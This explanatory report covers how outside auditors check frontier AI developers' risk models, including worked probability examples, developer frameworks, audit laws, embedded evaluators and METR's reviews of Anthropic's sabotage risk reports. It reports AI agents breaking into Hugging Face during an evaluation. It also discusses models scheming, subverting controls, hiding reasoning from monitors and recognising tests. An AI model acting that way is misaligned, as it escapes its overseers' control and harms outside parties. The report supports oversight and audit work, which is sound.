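# Auditing AI developers' risk models and reconciling them with independent reference models

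## What a risk model claims and what an audit of it checks

An AI risk model describes how an AI system could cause serious harm and estimates how likely each path to that harm is and how bad the harm would be. Developers of the most advanced systems can use such models to decide whether to release a system and which safeguards it needs, and governments have begun to ask for them. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls on its signatories to carry out "systemic risk modeling" with state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and that the field has not agreed on what they are. An auditor, meaning a person or body outside the developer who checks its risk model, therefore has no accepted standard to compare the model with and has to examine the reasoning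 behind it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. A scenario is an ordered chain of events that leads from a hazard, the source of danger, to a harm. In risk estimation, the analyst estimates the likelihood and severity of the scenario. The pairing comes from older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines risk by three questions, listed in its *Probabilistic risk analysis*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

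### A worked example

Suppose that people try 100 times a year to use an AI system for a certain kind of cyberattack. One attempt in ten gets past the safeguards. Of the attempts that get past, one in fifty ends in a successful attack. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the usual one:

100 attempts a year × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2 harmful events a year

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), also from SaferAI, uses the same form and adds a third term for the size of the harm. If a successful attack does $5 million of damage on average, the risk is $1 million a year.

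The result of 0.2 attacks a year is a frequency, which NRC staff define as the average number of occurrences per unit of time. This averages out to one attack every five years, though the time between attacks can vary. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

An event tree lays out the chain forwards in time. The analyst starts from an initiating event, here an attempt at misuse, and draws a branch wherever a safeguard or a later step can succeed or fail. This tree has three ends, and the attempts that reach them add up to the 100 at the start.

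| How the attempt ends | Calculation | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop it | 100 × 0.9 | 90 |
| It gets past the safeguards and the attack fails | 100 × 0.1 × 0.98 | 9.8 |
| It gets past the safeguards and the attack succeeds | 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.2 |

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to its possible causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND and OR, and keeps dividing them until the data don't support a finer division. For example, the unwanted event might be "an attempt gets past the safeguards", where the developer has trained its model to refuse such requests, runs a separate filter over the answers, and exempts a few trusted customers' accounts from both. An attempt gets through if the user defeats the refusals AND the filter misses the answer, OR if the user works from an exempt account. Analysts usually combine the two kinds of tree, using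 fault trees to work out the probabilities at the branches of the event tree.

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to produce the unwanted event. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave a combination that is no longer enough. The fault tree above has two minimal cut sets. The first is the defeated refusal together with the missed answer. The second is the exempt account alone, which deserves attention even if it is rare because there is no second safeguard to prevent the event.

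In the tree, two of the 100 attempts come from exempt accounts. Users get past the refusals in 20 others, and the filter misses 8 of those 20. Ten attempts therefore get through, which is the 0.1 in the chain. The filter's miss rate of 8 in 20, or 0.4, is a conditional probability, the probability of a miss given that the refusals have failed. In general testing, the same filter might miss only 0.1 of harmful answers. An analyst who used that figure would count 2 missed attempts instead of 8, and the final result would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 events a year. The two rates differ because a user who can get past the refusals probably also knows how to disguise the answer. When one failure makes another more likely, the link between them is a dependency, and it needs its own calculations.

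### Best estimates and conservative bounds

An analyst who is unsure of a number can enter the most realistic value or a deliberately pessimistic one. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms describes a best estimate as one based on the most realistic assumptions available. A bounding analysis uses assumptions that make the result at least as frequent and as large as the worst credible outcome. An assumption or error is conservative if it makes the estimated risk higher than the real risk, and non-conservative if it makes it lower.

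A bound can save the work of measuring an input. With no data on the safeguards, the analyst can assume that they always fail, which gives 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 2 events a year. If two events a year were tolerable, nobody would have to measure the safeguards. But this assumption is pessimistic only about the safeguards, and the estimate can still be too low if another input is wrong. If the true number of attempts is 5,000 and the safeguards work as first described, the real frequency is 10 events a year, five times the estimate.

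NRC staff want risk models to be realistic, with caution added when decisions are made. They quote the commission's reactor safety advisers, who warned in 1991 that if analysts and decision-makers both add conservatism, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". In practice, analysts often start with conservative assumptions and refine only the scenarios that matter. NRC staff accept this as efficient but caution that the unrefined parts can mislead someone who later uses the same model to answer a different question.

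Even a realistic estimate involves a choice of central value, which an auditor should ask about. The NRC staff give the example of a reactor whose core damage frequency (the estimated number of reactor-core accidents per reactor per year) probably lies between 1 and 100 in a million. On the lognormal distribution they assume, the most likely value is 1.4 in a million, the median is 10 and the mean is 27, so the largest is 19 times the smallest. The NRC's guidance is to compare the mean with its criteria. The gap between these values widens as uncertainty grows, and uncertainty is presumably greater for AI, so a developer that reports a single figure should state which one it is. A full distribution would be better still. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of risk analyses that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell drew up in 1996. It runs from naming the hazard, through worst cases,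 plausible upper bounds and single best estimates, to a family of curves that show both the chance of each level of damage and the analysts' confidence in it.

### Simplified and detailed models

A detailed analysis is a risk model of one specific system as built and deployed, usually made by the developer or operator. A reference model is a simplified, standardised risk model that an auditor or regulator maintains to check the models of many developers or operators. The NRC, for example, maintains its own models of all operating commercial reactors in the United States. For the cyberattack chain, a reference model might contain only the three numbers and use the same three steps for every developer. The detailed analysis would contain the fault tree behind the 0.1, including the exempt accounts.

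More detail does not always make a risk model more accurate. Murray and colleagues describe both advantages and drawbacks to splitting a model into smaller steps. Experts find small steps easier to estimate, and an analyst can match each one to a particular test and see where the risk comes from. But each split forces the analyst to name specific pathways, which leaves out some real ones that an expert judging the step as a whole would have allowed for. Experts who each judge a fragment may also have different attacks in mind, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen. Experience with nuclear reactors supports including more detail. NRC staff report that analysts could generalize about which accidents tend to matter across the fleet, but the scenarios that mattered at any one plant depended heavily on its design and operation. A reference model can therefore reveal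 that a developer has left out a path common to most systems, but it is a poor guide to paths found in only one system.

### Capability evaluations and safety cases

A capability evaluation is easy to confuse with an audit of a risk model. It measures what an AI system can do, for example how many of a set of hacking exercises it solves. Touzet and colleagues insist that such scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. In the chain, a hacking test bears mainly on the 0.02. Estimating how many people will try and how often the safeguards hold requires other evidence. Even the 0.02 does not follow directly from the score. To get from a score to a probability, Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given test task is the hardest the model can solve more than 90% of the time, and then to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. An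 auditor has to check the experts' judgement as well as the score.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Its author starts from the claim that the system is safe and gathers support for it, whereas a risk modeller starts from the hazard and looks for ways it could lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues think that starting from the claim of safety leaves failure paths unexplored. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who set out to prove safety tend to notice the evidence in favour of it. They also concede that a risk model shares one weakness with a safety case, since high confidence in the final figure requires high confidence in every number used to produce it.

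A developer may use its risk model as evidence in a safety case, to support the claim that it has found and estimated all the key hazards. In Britain, risk models already support safety cases for nuclear sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses these safety cases, and its *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* guides inspectors on the risk models.

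### The auditor's four questions

An auditor of a risk model needs answers to four questions:

- Are the scenarios complete?
- Is the logic right?
- Does the evidence support the numbers?
- Does the conclusion follow?

Completeness is the hardest question for AI. The nuclear method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), lists accident sequences and calculates their frequencies, and it assumes that analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system fails. Jackson and colleagues judge that assumption a poor fit for general-purpose systems that operate in open-ended settings. Since nobody can list every scenario, the auditor examines how the developer chose which to include. In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then narrowed the list using the historical record, plausibility and how AI helps attackers. An auditor can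 test rules like these and check which scenarios they excluded. NRC staff note that a scenario's absence from a model does not mean the analysts thought it impossible. They may have judged it unimportant or not known of it, and the developer can give a reason only if they judged it unimportant. Expert opinion is a weak safeguard against omissions. In 1975, the first comprehensive reactor study found, contrary to the prevailing view, that a small pipe break could matter more than the large break that plants were designed to withstand.

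The Electric Power Research Institute's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), written for risk analysts, recommends using cut sets to confirm that a fault tree's logic is correct. Its checks include looking for single points of failure and expected symmetry. If two products have identical filters and only one of the filters appears in the cut sets, the analyst has probably made a modelling mistake. These checks have limits for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) observes that an analyst can break a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot do the same with a neural network, which may also fail in ways the fault tree leaves out. A fault tree therefore gives an auditor much more to test when it covers the safeguards around a model than when it covers the model's own behaviour.

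Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three. They conclude that their review process works, at least for cyber risks. With one reviewer and three planted errors, the result supports only the claim that a specialist can catch a wrong estimate when its reasoning is written down. It does not give a detection rate or show whether reviewers catch errors they share with the modeller. When there is very little data, Wisakanto and colleagues advise against exact probabilities and prefer broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The auditor then checks whether the evidence rules out the neighbouring band, instead of checking an exact figure.

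To conclude that the risk is acceptable, a developer has to compare the result with a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It shows that any two of the limit, the system's capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. The cyberattack chain's 0.2 events a year, or an 18% chance of at least one, would exceed the 10% limit. A 10% chance corresponds to −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 events a year, so with 100 attempts and a success rate of 0.02, the safeguards could let through at most 0.053 of attempts rather than 0.1. If a more capable model doubled the success rate, that maximum would halve to 0.026, so showing only that safeguards have improved since the last model does not show that the risk is acceptable.

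### Two routes to an answer

An auditor can review the developer's argument or build an independent model. Review is well established in nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long published guidance for regulators who examine operators' risk models, including *Review of Probabilistic Safety Assessments by Regulatory Bodies* (2002). The reviewer follows each input through to the result, which can expose faulty arithmetic, a test score that does not bear on the step it supposedly supports, or a conclusion stronger than the figures allow. Review depends on documentation, because the reviewer can easily share an assumption that the developer never wrote down. It is also poor at finding missing scenarios, because it starts from what the developer included.

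An auditor who builds an independent model before studying the developer's can notice what the developer's leaves out. For example, the auditor's model might include stolen passwords for exempt accounts when the developer's does not. But a difference between the two models does not show which is wrong, and the auditor's may be cruder. The two teams can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same published tests and experts.

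Agreement on the total is not enough either. Suppose the auditor estimates that there are 400 attempts a year, that 5% of them get past the safeguards, and that 1% of those succeed. This gives 0.2 events a year, the same as the developer's figure, even though the two disagree about every number in the chain. If the auditor is right about the attempts and the developer is right about the other two numbers, the true frequency is 0.8 events a year.

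## What AI developers produce and what auditors may see

An auditor has to find a developer's risk model before checking it. The leading developers write two kinds of document about severe risks. A safety framework is a standing policy that names the risks the company tracks, the level of capability at which it will act, and the safeguards it will then apply. A risk report or safety case argues that the risk from particular systems is acceptable. Frameworks are more common, and even a long and detailed one may not contain a risk model.

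### Scenarios, probabilities and thresholds

The documents of four leading developers differ in how much of a risk model they contain.

| Document | Scenarios | Likelihood of harm | What the decision turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Pathways to harm for its current systems | In words | An overall judgement of the risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None in full | Not given | High and Critical capability thresholds |
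| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Reasons that link some thresholds to a threat | Not given | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome | Not given | Whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that only Meta and xAI, out of twelve developers, had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways in their frameworks. One of Meta's scenarios is an automated attack on a fully patched company network. The attacker gets in, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves between machines and takes the data out. Meta also names the capability that would make the attack possible. An auditor could draw an event tree from this description but would have to supply every number in it. xAI lists five steps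 towards a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this list the best published example.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could introduce new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework leaves unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. Like the test scores behind it, a capability threshold supplies only one of the inputs a risk model needs.

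Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels work in a similar way. The company gives reasons for some of the security measures it attaches to a level, such as the possibility that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones. But it ties the levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the risk or the harm. It also sets no criterion for acceptable risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

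Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a detailed analysis. They are central to version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, and cover the systems the company runs, with their safeguards. A 2025 pilot report on sabotage by the company's own models examined the pathways to harm and judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. An auditor can test the argument for such a judgment, but cannot multiply it through a chain of probabilities or compare it with a numerical limit, because it is not a number.

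OpenAI now writes safety cases as well. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that in September 2026 the company promised to let outside organisations evaluate its safety cases for both training and deployment. Training needs a safety case because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

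Auditors should also check which policy they are reading. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. When it was published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If a company's two documents differ, a regulator may be enforcing one while the company makes its risk decisions under the other.

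### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one, as they had pledged to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They took 65 weighted criteria from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more reviewed them all.

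The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 51% overall, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, so developers have little to copy from each other in that area.

On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. None scored above 10% for updating its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Only Anthropic mentioned third-party validation of risk models. It expected model security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling", but made no such commitment for its main risk domains.

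The study also found no measurable limits on how often safeguards against misuse may fail. A company could, for example, require that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) succeed. If a developer states neither such a limit nor the tolerable risk behind it, the auditor cannot repeat the calculation that gave 0.053 in the cyberattack example.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also reserved the right to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. An auditor therefore has to check whether an estimate covers the whole risk or only the part the developer adds.

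These scores measure only what companies have written in one document, so a company with a good unpublished risk model would still score badly, and one that ignores its own policy could score well. The scores also depend on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of practices, gave them 5% and 20%. The study comes from SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3. An auditor can use the study as a list of likely gaps, but it is weak evidence of what a company has in its files.

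### Who can demand an audit

Most of the laws and pledges so far let an outsider check whether a company follows its own policy. If the policy is to compare each model with a capability threshold, the auditor checks that the company made the comparison. Few of these laws and pledges let the auditor examine the risk model to judge whether the threshold is set at the right level.

The European Union's rules go furthest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code asks them to model each systemic risk, estimate its probability and severity, and report the work to the Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, it also asks them to bring in independent external evaluators, who test the AI model rather than review the risk model. The Commission can review the risk model. Since August 2026 it has been able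 to enforce the act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate an AI model, and request access to source code.

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The first audits are due in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

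The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, which requires the company to publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds and applies mitigations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, therefore describes the audits as checks of companies against their own standards. The auditor might still gain access to the risk model because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and deciding whether the published summary misleads may require examining the risk assessment. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which limits this possibility.

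The Illinois auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published under the act, but the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes or copies. An auditor under those terms should agree at the start on how to record calculations, or nobody will be able to repeat them later. The company has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

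California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Neither therefore gives an outside auditor access to the risk model behind the published documents. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiation.

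Two other California bills concern the auditors. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers, and such a body could examine risk models if its rules provided for it. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors but would not specify what they examine. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) still counted the Illinois act as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. It also described a federal discussion draft that would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar system.

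Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor could review a risk model under either description, but neither requires a company to allow it.

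### Evaluators inside the companies

Also in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The terms the two companies have since agreed to are quite different.

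Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

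METR's work covers the risk model. METR has already reviewed several Risk Reports and will publish its own risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, but it has less access than METR and cannot publish without Anthropic's approval. Excluding customer data makes misuse risks harder to check, because the number of attempts and the filter's miss rate in real use both depend on what customers do. The evaluator would need Anthropic to supply totals or anonymised samples.

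OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims about whether models subvert the controls on them:

- Training did not give models an incentive to do it.
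- Strong testing does not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on the scope and quality of the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

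Each pilot can test evidence that a safety case might use, but none reviews a complete safety case. The pilots also do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi objects to in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Critics also object to limits on assessors' access to employees and internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

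Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that some accounts are exempt from the filter. If OpenAI declined to attest to this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it could reveal the exemption only if it found separate evidence. An auditor working under these terms should therefore follow up every interview with a request for records.

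### AI Assurance Levels

Audits with such different access cannot support equally strong conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditor took on trust. Higher levels require more access, which can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

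AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of one system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less and needs access across the relevant systems and processes. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

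Based on these descriptions, OpenAI's pilots look like AAL-1 audits with unusually good access to some material, and METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. An auditor at AAL-1 can check a risk model's arithmetic and whether the supplied evidence supports the numbers, but has little way of knowing whether the company left out unfavourable tests, which an auditor with AAL-2 access can look for.

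Auditors need enough time to read the material they can access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a change to the model or its safeguards.

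### What to request

An auditor should make these requests in writing before agreeing on the scope, and should list every refusal in the audit report. The first three matter most, because without them the auditor cannot tell what the other evidence is meant to support.

- The risk model in working form, with its scenarios, event and fault trees, spreadsheets and code. This should include the scenarios the developer considered and dropped, with the reasons.
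- The limit the developer compares the result with, how it chose that limit, and whether the estimate covers the total risk or only the developer's addition.
- The boundary conditions, meaning what the model takes as given: the versions of the AI system, the period, the groups of users, internal uses, the safeguards in force and every account or product exempt from them.
- Unredacted versions of the framework, risk reports, safety cases and system cards, with earlier versions and the reasons for changes.
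- Full results of capability evaluations, including transcripts, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and runs the developer discarded.
- Records of expert judgement, with the questions, each expert's separate estimates and the written reasons.
- Test data on each safeguard, including how often the later ones fail when the earlier ones have already failed.
- Counts of attempted misuse, as totals or anonymised samples if customer data is off limits.
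- Records of incidents and near misses, including those the developer never published. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro reports.
- Training records and saved intermediate versions of the model, if the risk model relies on claims about what training did or did not encourage.
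- Minutes and papers of the decisions to train, use or release the system, including any dissent.
- Earlier outside reviews, published or not, with the terms that governed their access and publication.
- Private interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses, including people who built the safeguards and people who disagreed with the risk estimate.

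## Reviewing a developer's risk report

An auditor who has the developer's documents would naturally start with the argument in them. The fullest public examples are METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, written between October 2025 and May 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but in May 2026 it also found that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish that conclusion.

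### Turning a report into claims

A risk report is mostly prose, so the auditor first has to rewrite it as a list of claims. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage is about 60 pages long. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explains that he and his colleagues at Anthropic had hoped to make three separate cases: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend it, and that the company would notice and intervene if it tried. None was strong enough alone, so they listed nine pathways to catastrophe, defended a few dozen smaller claims, and explained for each pathway how those claims together kept the risk low. An auditor has to trace such an argument carefully because one claim may support the conclusions about several pathways.

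METR picks out the claims that carry the argument and makes three judgements about each:

- **Adequacy of information:** has Anthropic explained the evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily fill?
- **Analytical rigour:** does the reasoning support the claim?
- **Agreement:** does METR believe the claim, given this evidence and anything else it knows?

METR also grades each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the three reviews.

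An auditor can follow the same approach in five steps:

1. Write out the argument as numbered claims that end in the conclusion.
2. List the evidence for each claim, and cross out anything that would look the same if the claim were false.
3. Take each inference in turn, suppose that its premises are true, and look for ways the conclusion could still be false.
4. Look for paths to harm that none of the claims rules out.
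5. Judge whether the developer's evidence supports the conclusion, and then judge separately whether the conclusion is true.

The auditor should also check whether the developer's concessions are reflected in its conclusions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in its August 2026 report without changing its conclusions. If a developer admits that a test is unreliable, it should weaken every claim that relies on that test.

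### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that the model fell below the capability threshold for which it was developing such reports, so its policy did not depend on the result. METR worked on successive drafts for about two months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nonpublic material the reviewers saw, which included the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence behind the threshold decision.

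METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors and whether any employee had made a whistleblowing report about the assessment.

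Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked follow-up questions, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This weakened the report's argument, which relied partly on monitors that read this reasoning, because harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence if training has encouraged the model to produce it. Anthropic revised parts of the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adds that the exercise supported changes in how the company trains its models.

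Some of METR's objections were about whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, citing its susceptibility to jailbreaks as partial evidence. METR replied that this susceptibility has almost no bearing on how well a model carries out complex tasks. Anthropic also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that Anthropic's conclusions also depended on simpler reasoning, such as recognising a test, which the claim did not cover.

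An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. Anthropic fixed many of them, so the final review listed only 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also suggested that Anthropic state which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

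### The report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a newer model and eight pathways. METR completed its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in about three weeks. The reviewers again saw the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and they asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points.

METR's main objection concerned the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that Anthropic used to look for dangerous goals. If Opus 4.6 recognised the artificial scenarios as tests, good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the assessment. Three of the eight pathways relied on this assessment,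 and for those METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low. An auditor who checked each pathway separately and assumed the assessment was reliable would have missed the problem.

The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR examined more closely in its next review.

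METR found a missing assumption by comparing Anthropic's 2026 report with the 2025 pilot. In the pilot, Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models, including that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The 2026 list omitted this condition, although one of the eight pathways was sabotage inside other AI developers.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but METR also thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

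After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. For example, it had objected that Anthropic looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training might also produce them. METR dropped this objection and fully agreed with the claim in question. Its objections to the alignment assessment and the survey remained because Anthropic would need new experiments to answer them.

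Like Anthropic, METR concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### The section on automated research, May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discusses the danger that AI systems could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

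For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR received a nonpublic supplement with an internal review, some results of monitoring for faster AI research, and the staff survey questions. It also reused evidence from the March review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR does not say how many new questions it asked. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April.

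METR reduced the central argument to three claims and graded Anthropic's reasoning for each.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

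METR therefore accepted the starting point and the conclusion but doubted the step that joined them.

#### The survey

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show whether it was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

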